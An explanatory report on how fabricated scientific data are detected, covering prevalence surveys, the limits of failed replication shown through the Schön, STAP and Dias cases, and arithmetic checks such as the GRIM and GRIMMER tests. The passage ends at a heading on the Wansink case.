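# How fabricated scientific data are detected, and what this shows about catching a deliberate concealer

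## What fabricated data are and why they are hard to notice

Data fabrication is the invention of measurements or results. Falsification, a related offense, distorts real data. Both mislead scientists who build on the published results, and in medicine they can put patients at risk. Well-known offenders include the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön and the social psychologist Diederik Stapel. Journals rarely audit the data behind the papers they publish, so exposure has mostly depended on suspicious colleagues and readers.

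The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them." Falsification is broader and includes manipulating materials, equipment or processes, as well as changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. A scientist who leaves out inconvenient measurements may therefore be falsifying data without recording a false number. The third and last category of research misconduct in the regulation is plagiarism, which leaves the data intact.

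The Office of Research Integrity states in *Honest Error* (2025), its guidance for institutions that receive US public health funding, that mistakes and differences of opinion are not misconduct. The current federal regulation, published online in the eCFR, requires that the act be intentional, knowing or reckless. In this report, "fabricator" means anyone who fabricates or falsifies data on purpose. But a mistake and a fraud can leave the same trace. Hartgerink and Wicherts (2016), in *Research practices and assessment of research misconduct*, give the example of a printed average that lies outside the range of the scale used to measure it. Such a result is scientifically invalid whatever its cause, but it could come from a slip or from invention.

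### A data set of eight people

Most detection methods use a few statistical figures, which can be explained with a hypothetical experiment. In it, eight people drink either tea or water, listen to a list of 20 words, and write down as many as they can remember. The experimenter also asks how long they slept the night before.

| Person | Drink | Hours slept | Words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tea | 5 | 8 |
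| B | Tea | 7 | 12 |
| C | Tea | 6 | 13 |
| D | Tea | 8 | 15 |
| E | Water | 5 | 6 |
| F | Water | 6 | 9 |
| G | Water | 8 | 10 |
| H | Water | 7 | 11 |

These rows are the raw data. Papers often print only the summary statistics computed from them. The mean, or average, is 12 words for tea and 9 for water. The standard deviation describes how widely the scores spread around their mean. To calculate it, you square each score's distance from the mean, add the squares, divide by one less than the number of scores, and take the square root. The result is 2.9 for tea and 2.2 for water. An effect size puts the gap between groups on a common scale. The usual one, Cohen's d, divides the gap by the two groups' combined standard deviation, which here gives 3 / 2.6, or about 1.2. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line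 relationship. The correlation between sleep and words recalled is 0.71.

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as big as the observed three words if tea makes no difference. In that case, each person would have recalled the same number of words with or without it. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, and 14 of them produce a gap of three words or more in one direction or the other, so the p-value is 14/70, or 0.20. (Many papers use a formula called the t-test instead of counting, which gives 0.15 here.) By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A significant result where no real effect exists is called a false positive, and at this threshold about one in twenty honest tests of something that does nothing will produce one.

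Suppose person A's score reads 18 instead of 8. The tea group's mean rises to 14.5 and d to 2.3. Only 2 of the 70 divisions now give so large a gap, so p drops to 0.03 and the experiment appears to have worked. The file would be identical whether a tired assistant hit an extra key or the experimenter changed the score deliberately. Because person A slept only five hours, the change also lowers the correlation between sleep and recall from 0.71 to 0.06. Someone focused on the gap between tea and water might never think to check that correlation.

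### Four ways to cheat

The crudest method is to invent everything. The experimenter recruits nobody and types in eight rows. This allows any result, but the experimenter then has to produce every property of the data, including the spread of the scores and their relationship to sleep, either from imagination or with a computer program.

Altering real data on a large scale takes less work. An experimenter who has run the study can add three words to every tea drinker's score, swap the labels on some of the cups, or drop person A, which raises the tea group's mean from 12 to 13.3. Much of the data's natural irregularity survives. For instance, adding three to every score in a group doesn't change its standard deviation.

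A fabricator can also copy rows from an old study, their own or someone else's, and present them as new. The numbers are realistic because they are real, and only their stated origin is false. The copying can be detected by comparing the rows with the original, which still exists somewhere.

Finally, a fabricator can change only a few values, like the 18 above. This disturbs the data least and is the hardest to tell from an accidental error. Changing one score was enough among eight people, but among 800 it would barely move the mean, so the fabricator would have to change many more.

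The line between fabrication and ordinary sloppiness is blurred, especially when data are missing. *Questionable Research Practices* (Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues, 2026) pooled 20 surveys in which researchers reported their own questionable practices. Respondents most often admitted to omitting information, such as data points or contrary studies. Some omissions are justified, such as discarding readings from a faulty instrument. A fabricator who deletes eight participants with inconvenient results can therefore hope to pass for a researcher who had a good reason to exclude them.

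### An adversary who knows what the reader expects

Scientists have little practice in dealing with evidence that somebody has shaped to fool them. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that this naivety is a useful adaptation to their work. He contrasted research with a contest between people trying to communicate and an opponent trying to jam the signal, in which both sides bluff and adapt to each other's moves. Inanimate nature may be hard to interpret, but it does not change its behavior to frustrate a physicist who makes progress. Wiener conceded some exceptions in the life sciences, where a conquered germ may mutate. Otherwise, he held, a researcher who thought like a police detective would spend most of the time guarding against tricks that nobody was going to play.

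This argument is hard to fault when it is about electrons, but a paper is a person's report about nature, and people can deliberately mislead. The argument still has force in the laboratory, because suspicion takes time and most colleagues are honest. Strategic concealment means hiding something by shaping the evidence to fit what the inquirers expect. Fabricators are very well placed to do this because they have usually trained in the same field as the reviewers, so they know which theory is in favour, which findings reviewers will welcome and roughly how large such effects tend to be. The d of 2.3 in the tea experiment might make a specialist suspicious, and an insider would have chosen a smaller effect.

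Inventing plausible results can take little guesswork. For the doctoral thesis *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020), psychologists agreed to fabricate results on the anchoring effect, the pull that a number mentioned in a question exerts on the answer. In the classic study, people first considered whether African countries made up more or less than 10% of the United Nations, or more or less than 65%. Their own estimates then averaged 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. Any psychologist who knows this literature knows which way the invented numbers should lean and by roughly how much. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) describes plans for a second study, in which fabricators would enter 100 invented figures into a spreadsheet and see at once whether they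 supported the hypothesis. Real fabricators can do the same on any office computer, adjusting the figures until they give the desired result.

In a 1941 essay excerpted in *j b s haldane on statistical fraud* (2012), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane called a more careful kind of faking "second order faking". A simple faker makes the results agree with the theory. A second-order faker remembers that real results never agree with it perfectly, and adds a believable amount of disagreement. Haldane's example of someone who had not done this was Moewus, a Berlin researcher whose reported counts of algae fitted theory very closely. By Haldane's reckoning, if the whole human race repeated the work monthly for a million million years, it could expect so good a fit once. Haldane added, tongue in cheek, that he was not suggesting Moewus had faked anything.

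Fabricated data are also hard to notice because few people check for them. Crone and Green (2025) observe in *Tools of the data detective* that psychologists largely assume their colleagues collect real data and analyse them honestly. Hartgerink and Wicherts add that reviewers and editors appear to pay no attention to possible signs of misconduct. They reproduce a table from a since-retracted paper by Stapel in which 15 of the 32 cells have exactly the same mean and standard deviation as another cell. The duplication was not subtle, but the paper passed peer review.

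It is uncertain whether more watchful reviewers would deter anyone. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a national survey that asked Dutch academics how likely they thought reviewers were to detect bad practice. For each standard deviation higher on that scale, the odds of admitting fabrication or falsification were nearly 40% lower. Deterrence would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if people who had got away with misconduct had learned how little reviewers notice.

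### How many do it, and how many are found

For many years the standard figure for how many scientists fabricate or falsify data was about 2%. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined seven surveys in which scientists described their own conduct and found that 1.97% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). In twelve surveys that asked about colleagues, about 14% of respondents knew of one who had falsified data. The 14% cannot be read as a rate of cheating, since several people may have had the same colleague in mind.

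Answers also depend on the wording. Fanelli found lower rates when questionnaires used the words "fabrication" or "falsification". *Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty* (2025), a survey of 70 academics in Uganda, shows the same pattern. One person admitted to falsifying data, while seven said they had changed data before or after analysing them. Some of the seven may only have been correcting typing errors.

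The Dutch survey gave much higher figures. Of 6,813 respondents, an estimated 4.3% had fabricated and 4.2% had falsified within the previous three years, and 8.3% had done at least one of the two. Gopalakrishna and colleagues used a method called randomized response. In a common version, dice or some other chance device determine which respondents must give a fixed answer whatever the truth, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. The researchers then subtract the expected number of forced answers. This is meant to make it safe to answer honestly, but it may not succeed. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tried the technique on people whose cheating in a dice game they could check, and two popular versions did no better than a direct question at reducing false answers. The response rate in the Dutch survey, where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate it, was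 only about 21%, and nobody knows whether cheats were more or less inclined to reply. The 8.3% estimate is therefore worth taking seriously but quite uncertain. Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues also caution that the share of researchers who have committed misconduct at least once does not show how much of the published literature is affected.

Very few offenders are known compared with these numbers. Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen put the number of new cases at about a dozen a year in the United States and the Netherlands together, among roughly 300,000 researchers. If 2% have cheated, that makes 6,000 people, and Hartgerink's thesis concludes that the detection rate is below 1%. This is a loose comparison, because it sets one year's discoveries against offences committed over whole careers. Over thirty years, a dozen a year would add up to 360 cases, or 6% of the 6,000. The Dutch figure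 allows a fairer comparison because it covers only three years. If it applies to both countries, there were nearly 25,000 offenders in three years and 36 discoveries, or about one in 700. The true rate could be far from either figure, but it is hard to find assumptions under which most fabricators get caught.

Routine checks also suggest that misconduct often goes unnoticed. In the counts Fanelli collected, confirmed government cases of misconduct amount to one in 10,000 American scientists, or even one in 100,000. But when the US Food and Drug Administration routinely audited clinical studies between 1977 and 1990, it judged 2% of the investigators guilty of serious misconduct. Part of the difference may arise because clinical investigators are not typical of all scientists, but much of it is probably because the FDA went looking for misconduct.

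The known cases are therefore a small and unrepresentative sample. If there were 1,000 fabricators, 100 careless and 900 careful, and a statistical test exposed 90 of the careless and 9 of the careful, the public record would hold 99 cases, about nine-tenths of them careless. Readers of that record would wrongly conclude that most fabricators are careless. A researcher who tried the test on those 99 cases would find that it worked every time, although it had missed 90% of all the fabricators. Hartgerink makes this point about the methods in actual use, whose success is probably overstated when judged by known cases because the undetected ones are missing from the comparison. The same bias affects how to interpret Hartgerink and Wicherts's remark that the data in exposed cases are often quite extraordinary, since ordinary-looking data would have been less likely to be exposed.

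Cases that begin with a colleague's report are less distorted in this way, because the colleague may have noticed an empty laboratory or a missing file rather than anything odd in the numbers. According to Hartgerink and Wicherts, whistleblowing by attentive researchers is the most frequent route to discovery. But it also misses some cases, because a potential whistleblower often works closely with the suspect and may lose joint papers to retraction, so some suspicions never reach anyone who could act on them. A fabricator who works alone also gives colleagues very little to report.

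## Failed replication and the Schön case

Jan Hendrik Schön did almost all of the important work in his papers alone, so his colleagues saw little that they could have reported. That left replication, in which other laboratories repeat a study with new data to see whether they get the same result. For more than two years physicists tried and failed to reproduce Schön's discoveries, but hardly any of them concluded that he had made the results up.

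### The output at Bell Labs

In 1998, just before he finished a doctorate at the University of Konstanz in Germany, Schön joined Bell Labs, the New Jersey research center whose scientists had invented the transistor. He worked on organic materials, which are crystals and plastics built on carbon. Most conduct electricity badly, but industry hoped that improved versions might replace silicon.

Schön's main tool was the field-effect transistor, which Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes. The experimenter coats a thin crystal with an insulator, usually aluminum oxide, and puts an electrode called the gate on top. A voltage on the gate draws extra charge to the crystal's surface, which makes the crystal conduct better. More voltage brings more charge, until the insulator breaks down. Other groups' insulators broke down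 before anything remarkable happened. Schön reported oxide films that survived much stronger fields, and said he had used them to turn carbon-based crystals and even a plastic into superconductors, which carry current without resistance. He also reported an organic laser and a transistor made from a single molecule.

Farrar (2002), in *For whom the Bell tolls?*, counted 74 papers by Schön in two and a half years, 15 of them in *Nature* and *Science*. By 2001, according to Garisto (2022), in *September 2002*, Schön was publishing a paper every eight days, and physicists talked openly of a Nobel Prize.

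Schön's faking seems to have begun small. Garisto, drawing on the journalist Eugenie Reich's book about the case, writes that Schön smoothed his data as a student to bring them closer to accepted values. When his first transistors at Bell Labs gave disappointing currents, he pulled the curve on a plot upward, and journal editors became much more interested. He noted his measurements on scraps of paper and later threw them away.

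The journals' scrutiny then helped Schön make his papers more convincing. The historian David Kaiser, reviewing Reich's book in American Scientist (2009), explains that skeptical referees asked whether Schön had looked for some further effect or measured some other quantity. Schön learned from these questions what a doubter needed to see, and he supplied it in the next version. An honest author would have to return to the laboratory to answer them, and might find that the effect isn't there.

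### Why the failures did not end belief

Salon's *Big trouble in the world of "Big Physics"* (2002) reported that about 100 laboratory groups were working on Schön's results. Physicists had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to reproduce the main results. Doug Natelson of Rice University, who tried to make the plastic polythiophene superconduct, told Garisto that after a few months of failure he began to wonder how anyone could do it, but he also thought of himself as a beginner in the field.

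One good reason for that modesty was the samples. Christian Kloc, the Bell Labs chemist who grew most of the crystals, had been working on very pure ones since at least 1997, and a single kind of defect can trap the charges that the experiment depends on. A laboratory with worse crystals would expect worse results. The physicist David Goodstein, who taught research ethics, pointed out that results in this field are notoriously specific to the sample. He wrote in *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön* (2002) that nobody could prove cheating by showing that an effect was absent from another piece of material.

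The other explanation was skill. Schön made the crucial oxide layers in his old laboratory in Konstanz, on a sputtering machine, which deposits thin films. Farrar describes the machine as quite ordinary. Art Ramirez of Los Alamos National Laboratory once said that Schön had "magic hands". The machine's location also helped Schön, because when his colleagues in New Jersey asked how he prepared a sample, he could answer that the equipment was in Germany.

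Some of the failures were only partial. Ramirez's group used a field-effect device to lower the resistance of a crystal of carbon-60, a ball-shaped carbon molecule, enough to suggest a metal, and hoped to achieve superconductivity next. Partial success gave laboratories a reason to continue. Richard Friend, a leading British researcher on organic electronics, told Farrar that two years seemed a reasonable time to suspend disbelief, since major breakthroughs can rarely be explained at once.

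In April 2002 Schön told a conference that for some months he too had been unable to get the machine to produce such devices. Anyone who already believed that success depended on some delicate, unknown condition in the machine could take this as confirmation, although it might also have looked like a confession.

In December 2001, Paul Solomon of IBM and several colleagues wrote to *Nature* questioning the scientific reasoning in one of Schön's papers. The journal did not dispute their points but declined to publish the letter. Bell Labs managers had learned of problems with Schön's work that autumn and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

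### The identical noise

Every real measurement contains noise, small random variations caused by the instruments and surroundings, so even two runs on the same device have different noise. If curves from two different materials have identical noise, somebody has used one recording twice.

According to *Lessons from Schon* (2009), two physicists, Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo, found duplicated data in Schön's paper on molecular transistors by accident. They were trying to patent a gentler way of making electrical contact with organic molecules, and had turned to the paper to show how new their own work was. In April 2002 a small group of Bell Labs researchers contacted Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton. She and Paul McEuen of Cornell stayed up late one night comparing graphs.

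One pair of curves came from papers in *Nature* and *Science* about transistors made from slightly different layers of molecules. When overlaid, the curves matched in every wiggle at both the low-voltage and high-voltage ends. Schön said that he had mixed up the figures, and he published a corrected one. A mix-up could explain one pair, but McEuen then found the same high-voltage noise in an earlier paper about pentacene, a different material, and he and Sohn found two more sets of similar curves. Their suspicions now covered six papers. Schön was the lead author of all six and the only author they had in common.

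In May, Sohn and McEuen reported their findings to the journals, Schön, his senior coauthor Bertram Batlogg and the Bell Labs management. They had worked from published papers that anyone could have compared.

### What the Beasley committee found

Bell Labs appointed five investigators under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. Their findings appear in Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*. By June 20 they had received allegations about 25 papers with 20 coauthors, and they selected 24 of these allegations to examine in detail. Some concerned one data set used to represent several materials or devices, and others data too precise for a real experiment or results that contradicted known physics.

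The committee could not settle the matter from the raw data because Schön had deleted virtually all of the files. He said that his old computer had too little memory. The committee could not test his devices either, because he had damaged or discarded all of them, and the machine in Konstanz no longer made films of the necessary quality. He had not systematically kept laboratory records, and no coauthor had witnessed any of the most significant results.

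The committee did have electronic drafts of many of the papers. Pasting a graph into a document can also embed the data behind it, and the drafts contained the processed data files that Schön had used to plot his figures. The investigators could therefore compare numbers instead of judging by eye whether two lines looked alike.

Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes some of the investigators' findings. The paper on polythiophene showed how the plastic's resistance changed at four levels of surface charge. When the investigators divided one of the curves by 3.96, it matched another at every point but one. Real measurements at two charge levels would each have had their own noise. In a paper on carbon-60, the upper part of a curve came from a mathematical formula. Schön admitted the substitution and said he had thought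 a smoother curve would look better. A widely circulated manuscript on the oxide films reported breakdown strengths that followed a bell curve so closely that Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get such a close fit. Physicists had studied that manuscript intensely, hoping to learn how to make the films.

The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. Six more were troubling, but the evidence for misconduct was not compelling. The other two had no clear relationship to publications. Goodstein notes that the investigators followed US federal policy, under which misconduct must be more likely than not, a lower bar than in a criminal trial. They cleared every coauthor of misconduct. Bell Labs released the report and fired Schön on September 25, 2002, but he still insisted that he had seen the effects. With one exception, he had volunteered nothing about the questioned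 results until the investigators confronted him with documents.

Deleting the raw data gave Schön some protection. The committee could neither confirm nor refute his physical claims directly, and it made no judgment on them. With the original files, it might also have resolved the six troubling allegations. Misconduct was easier to establish than whether his claims were true, because two matching curves are evidence of misconduct however the plastic behaves at low temperature.

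Much of this evidence existed only because Schön had been careless. If he had used a computer to add new random noise to every copied curve, Hsu and Loo would have had nothing to notice. McEuen had found the recycled graphs but did not know about the fabricated data until the committee reported them, and he said he was shocked by "this other layer of stuff." Reich later found a few more instances that others had missed, so the 16 findings are a minimum.

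### How much a failed replication proves

Physicists who could not repeat Schön's work were right not to accuse him on that ground alone. A calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows why. Imagine 1,000 published studies, of which 20 are fabricated. The base rate, the share of all studies examined that are in fact fabricated, is then 2%. (This borrows the old survey figure for scientists, and the share of studies is probably lower.)

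Suppose other laboratories now repeat each study once, and fabricated results fail to replicate 95% of the time. Honest results can also fail, because the original was a false positive, the new study was too small to detect the effect, or the second team lacked a necessary skill. Suppose they fail 50% of the time.

| | Replication fails | Replication succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 19 | 1 | 20 |
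| Honest | 490 | 490 | 980 |
| All | 509 | 491 | 1,000 |

Of the 509 studies that fail, 19 are fabricated, which is 3.7%. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, is:

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.98) = 0.019 / 0.509 = 0.037

One failed replication has raised the probability of fabrication from 2% to about 4%, so someone who accused every author in the left-hand column would be wrong about 96 times out of 100.

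Even if fabricated results failed every time, they would make up only 20 of 510 failures, still about 4%, because there are so many honest failures. In a field where honest results failed only 5% of the time, there would be 49 honest failures alongside the 19 fabricated ones, and a failed result would have a 28% chance of being fabricated. A fabricator is therefore much safer in a field where honest results often fail to replicate. Goodstein had long taught that every case of faked data he had studied came from a field in which nobody expected precise reproducibility, and he had used this to explain why cheats turned up in biology and not in physics. Schön's area of physics turned out to have the same weakness.

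Schön's results failed in dozens of laboratories, but failures of the same experiment are not independent. If they were, each failure in the example would multiply the odds of fabrication by 95/50, or 1.9, and ten failures would raise the probability from 2% to about 93%. But an honest result can fail repeatedly for the same reason. If a faulty instrument misled the original scientist, the result will fail everywhere. If the result depends on a crystal that only one chemist can grow, it will fail in every laboratory without that crystal. In the extreme case, where the 490 honest studies that failed once would fail every later attempt, the probability would still be 3.7% after the hundredth failure. Reality lies somewhere between these two cases. A long run of failures is strong evidence that others cannot get the effect by following the published method, but much weaker evidence about why.

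By comparison, suppose that 4 of the 20 fabricated studies contain a graph whose noise is identical to that in a graph from a different experiment, and that one of the 980 honest studies does too because somebody attached the wrong file. Four of the five studies with matching noise are then fabricated, so a match means an 80% chance of fabrication. This check misses 16 of the 20 fabricated studies, but a match is strong evidence. Schön said that his matching graphs were an honest mix-up, which became harder to believe with each additional pair.

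### Fabricators who guess right

The assumption that fabricated results fail replication 95% of the time overstates how well replication detects fabrication, because it implies that fabricators nearly always invent false results. Many try to invent results that are true. Goodstein argued that people who fake data always think they know the right answer, and that they want to add a truth to science without the trouble of doing the experiment properly.

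Fabricators who know their field well will often guess the right result. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 studies are fabricated, and that fabricated results are true as often as honest ones, so that half of each fail to replicate. The failures then include 10 fabricated studies and 490 honest ones. Fabricated studies make up 2% of the failures, the same as their share of all the studies, so a failed replication gives no information about whether a study was fabricated. A cautious fabricator could do better still by inventing only results that everyone expects, while honest scientists take risks on uncertain ideas. If only 20% of the fabricated results failed, they would make up 4 of 494 failures, or 0.8%, and a failed replication would be a reason to trust the author slightly more.

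Schön seems to have been betting that others would confirm his results, and he wrote in his response to the committee that he believed they would. Martin Blume, the editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, offered only one explanation for why anyone would risk publishing spectacular fabrications: such a person might be a "true believer" who hoped for the credit when someone else confirmed the result. This hope was not absurd in 2002. Jochen Mannhart of the University of Augsburg, who worked on similar devices made from oxides, thought that researchers were getting close to the electrical conditions Schön had claimed. If one of them had found superconductivity in polythiophene, textbooks might have credited Schön with discovering it, and few people would have had any reason to look at his graphs again.

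Nobody knows how often fabricators have guessed correctly, because a fabricated result that replicates looks like ordinary successful science. Failed replication has helped expose only those who guessed wrong.

### Two later cases

Replication works faster when the experiment is easy to repeat. In January 2014 Haruko Obokata of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and her colleagues reported in two *Nature* papers that a short bath in weak acid could turn ordinary mouse cells into stem cells able to grow into almost any tissue. The process, called STAP (stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency), required no rare crystals or unusual machine, so stem-cell laboratories around the world tried it immediately. Within weeks scientists were reporting failures online, while readers found manipulated and reused images in the papers. RIKEN's investigators found Obokata guilty of misconduct on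 April 1, and *Nature* retracted both papers in July. By December RIKEN's own attempts to produce the cells had also failed, including Obokata's under supervision.

The STAP cell affair lasted less than a year, while the claims that made Schön famous survived for more than two. But RIKEN found misconduct in April 2014 on the basis of the images, months before its attempts to repeat the experiment ended. Those attempts served mainly to settle whether the cells existed.

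The case of Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, also concerns superconductors. Until recently these worked only in extreme cold, but in 2020 Dias and his colleagues announced one that worked at 288 kelvin, about 15 °C, when squeezed to 260 gigapascals, more than two million times atmospheric pressure. Few laboratories can reach such pressures, and the challenge came from an examination of the data rather than from failed replication. In November 2020 Jorge Hirsch of the University of California, San Diego, asked for the unprocessed magnetic measurements, and the team refused. They released the data after *Nature* added a note to the paper about the restriction. Chemistry World reports that Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel of the University of Geneva then analyzed them. According to Hirsch, the team could not have got the published results from those data or by the method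 the paper described. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, over the objections of all its authors.

In March 2023 Dias published a second claim, that a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen superconducted at 294 kelvin and only 1 gigapascal. Many more laboratories could test this material, and those that did failed to reproduce the result (Banks 2023, *Superconductivity 'damaged' as researchers look to move on from retractions*). But the team had given a success rate of only about 35% for its own samples. If each sample has a 35% chance of working, a laboratory that makes five will fail with all of them about 12% of the time (0.65⁵). A low stated success rate therefore makes every failed replication weaker evidence against the claim, whether or not the author intends it to.

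Russell Hemley of the University of Illinois Chicago appeared to confirm the result. He measured a drop in resistance at up to 276 kelvin and said that it agreed excellently with the *Nature* paper, though Dias's team had prepared the samples. Such a test can show that a material behaves in a certain way on another lab's instruments, but not that the published recipe produces the material.

Coauthors did more than replication to end the affair. Eight of the 2023 paper's eleven authors asked *Nature* to retract it, and the journal did so that November. In June 2024 *Physical Review Letters* withdrew a 2021 paper on another superconductor, bringing the number of retractions to five, according to Retraction Watch's *Superconductor researcher loses fifth paper* (2024). Most of the 2021 paper's coauthors had questioned figures that Dias alone had supplied, and the journal had repeatedly tried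 and failed to find the raw data, but Dias stood by the figures.

Three inquiries at Rochester had cleared Dias of misconduct. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the National Science Foundation, a US government funding agency, demanded another, which found evidence of data fabrication. Dias sued the university, alleging that the investigation was biased, and the courts dismissed the case. He no longer works there, Chemistry World reports. If the later inquiry was right, the three earlier ones and one outside measurement supported Dias even though data had been fabricated.

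### From a failed replication to a look at the data

In the Schön case, failed replication mattered mostly because it left the physicists who had tried it doubtful and frustrated. Dan Ralph of Cornell said his group already had serious doubts about the science when his colleague McEuen helped find the duplicated graphs. According to Sohn, people were increasingly frustrated that nobody could reproduce the results. Hsu and Loo found the first duplication by chance, but when Sohn and McEuen heard about it, they had reason to take it seriously and to search other papers for more. If dozens of laboratories had confirmed the devices, the matter might well have ended with Schön's correction of the matching graphs.

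Questions about a 2002 psychology study of deadlines have also involved a failed replication. But failed replications do not reliably lead people to examine the data. Reich observed that in the Schön case, among the many skeptics and the would-be replicators in dozens of laboratories, only a couple of researchers became whistleblowers, and the duplicated data persuaded them. The others could have compared the same published graphs at any time in those two years, but most were looking for what they were doing wrong in their own laboratories.

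Replication also depends on someone caring enough to try. Schön's claims attracted about 100 groups because they promised a new kind of electronics. If a fabricator reports a modest effect in a quiet field, other researchers may never try to replicate it, and few people would be surprised if they tried and failed. Blume said that his journals received 6 to 12 accusations of misconduct a year and very seldom a hint of fabricated data, "although we don't know what's not being caught."

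## Impossible arithmetic: the GRIM test and its relatives

Anyone with a calculator can check a paper's arithmetic in a few minutes, without a laboratory or the author's help. Sometimes this turns up an average that no set of answers could have produced.

### Why some averages cannot occur

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) explains the idea with an invented experiment on whether a soft drink makes people more willing to believe that pigs can fly. In the mock paper, 28 students drink it and then rate their belief in whole numbers from 1 to 7. The printed mean is 5.19.

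Because the 28 ratings are whole numbers, their total must be a whole number. If the total is 145, the mean is 145/28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18. If it is 146, the mean is 5.214, which rounds to 5.21. No total in between is possible, so 28 whole-number ratings cannot have a mean of 5.19.

GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. The granularity is the gap between one possible mean and the next, here 1/28, or about 0.036. The length of the scale and the size of the numbers don't affect it. In the tea experiment, the mean for a group of four people could only end in .00, .25, .50 or .75, however many words they recalled.

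The test works only when the gaps between possible means are wider than the rounding. Two decimal places allow 100 different endings, from .00 to .99. A group of 28 can produce only 28 of them, but a group of 100 can produce all of them, so any mean passes. For a group of N people, where N is less than 100, someone who makes up a mean without doing the division will pass by luck about N times in 100. But papers usually print several means, and independent made-up means are much less likely to all pass.

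| People in the group | Chance that one made-up mean passes | Chance that six all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 28 | 28% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 75 | 75% | 18% |
| 100 or more | 100% | 100% |

Many questionnaires average several questions for each person, which makes more means possible. The test can then catch an impossible mean reported to two decimal places only if the number of people times the number of questions is below 100. If 21 people answer three questions each, there are 63 answers, and a mean of 3.77 is impossible because 237/63 rounds to 3.76 and 238/63 to 3.78. *GRIM*, the guide to running the test with the scrutiny software package, gives the chance that a random mean fails as (10ᴰ − N × L) / 10ᴰ, where D is the number of decimal places, N the number of people and L the number of questions. When N × L is larger than 10ᴰ, the chance is zero.

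Percentages are easier to test because a percentage with one decimal place is a fraction with three, which raises the sample-size limit to 1,000 people. In a sample of 847, for instance, 29.1% is impossible, since 246 people make 29.0% and 247 make 29.2%.

### Failures in real papers

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They could use it on only 71, mostly because the others had no whole-number data or had groups that were too large. Of the 71 articles, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible value, and 16 contained several.

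Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. Eight authors sent data sets, and a ninth checked the figures and confirmed a mistake. All nine articles contained reporting errors, and two needed extensive corrections. Some authors had excluded participants but still counted them in the reported group size. In another article, a spreadsheet formula covered the wrong cells, so the calculation for the second group included the first group's mean and standard deviation as if they were two more participants. Other authors had copied numbers wrongly from their statistics program. In one case, Brown and Heathers had made some of the errors themselves, by misreading an average of several questions as a single rating.

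Brown and Heathers reported nothing about these nine articles that pointed to fabrication. But the other 12 authors never provided usable data. Five refused, two did not reply, one had left academia, and four agreed to share but never did. Fabricators have more reason than anyone to withhold their data, so we can't infer much about the other 12 from the nine who shared. Failing to share data isn't good evidence of fabrication either, because it is common. Brown and Heathers mention an earlier attempt to obtain data from 141 psychology authors, 73% of whom had sent nothing after six months.

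Because so many articles fail the test, a single impossible mean is weak evidence of fabrication, just as a single failed replication is. If 2% of articles were fabricated and all of them failed, they would make up only about 4% of the failures at the survey's 51% failure rate.

Other numbers reported with an impossible mean can help explain it. The most useful is t, the figure from which a t-test derives its p-value. Suppose two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, with t = 2.31. If the author types 5.63 instead of 5.36, the first mean becomes impossible, but the printed t still fits 5.36, which suggests a typing error.

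Someone who alters a mean would want the reported t to match it. In Brown and Heathers's mock experiment, the honest means are 4.79 and 4.27, with t = 1.40 and p = 0.17. The imaginary authors raise the first mean by 0.40, lower the second by the same amount, and report t = 3.56 and p < 0.001. Raising the mean of 28 whole-number ratings by 0.40 would add 11.2 points to their total, which is impossible. The reported t still fits the false means. Real values of t usually differ slightly from those recalculated from the printed means, because the printed means are rounded. Brown and Heathers therefore regard an exact match, when one of the means is impossible, as a strong sign that the author produced t with an online calculator instead of from data.

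### Standard deviations and p-values

Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, extended the method to standard deviations. The reason it works can be seen from a formula that uses two totals:

SD² = (total of the squared scores − (total of the scores)² / N) / (N − 1)

In the tea group, the four scores add up to 48 and their squares to 602, so SD² is (602 − 576) / 3 = 8.67 and the standard deviation is 2.94. Any four whole numbers with a mean of 12 add up to 48. Their squares must add up to an even number, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. The next possible total below 602 is therefore 600, which gives a standard deviation of 2.83, so no value between 2.83 and 2.94 is possible. A paper that reported a mean of 12.00 and a standard deviation of 2.90 for four people would contain an error, although each number looks normal by itself.

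Anaya had a computer list the possible values for each group size instead of deriving them this way. GRIMMER works best on small groups with a small standard deviation, because the possible values get closer together as either grows.

Another tool, statcheck, searches a paper for test results and recalculates their p-values. If the mock paper had printed t = 1.40 for its 55 students with p = 0.02, statcheck would have flagged it, since the right value is 0.17. However, as van der Zee, Anaya and Brown (2017) point out in *Statistical heartburn*, statcheck can't determine whether t itself is correct. It also skips results in tables and those that don't follow psychology's standard format.

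### The Wansink case

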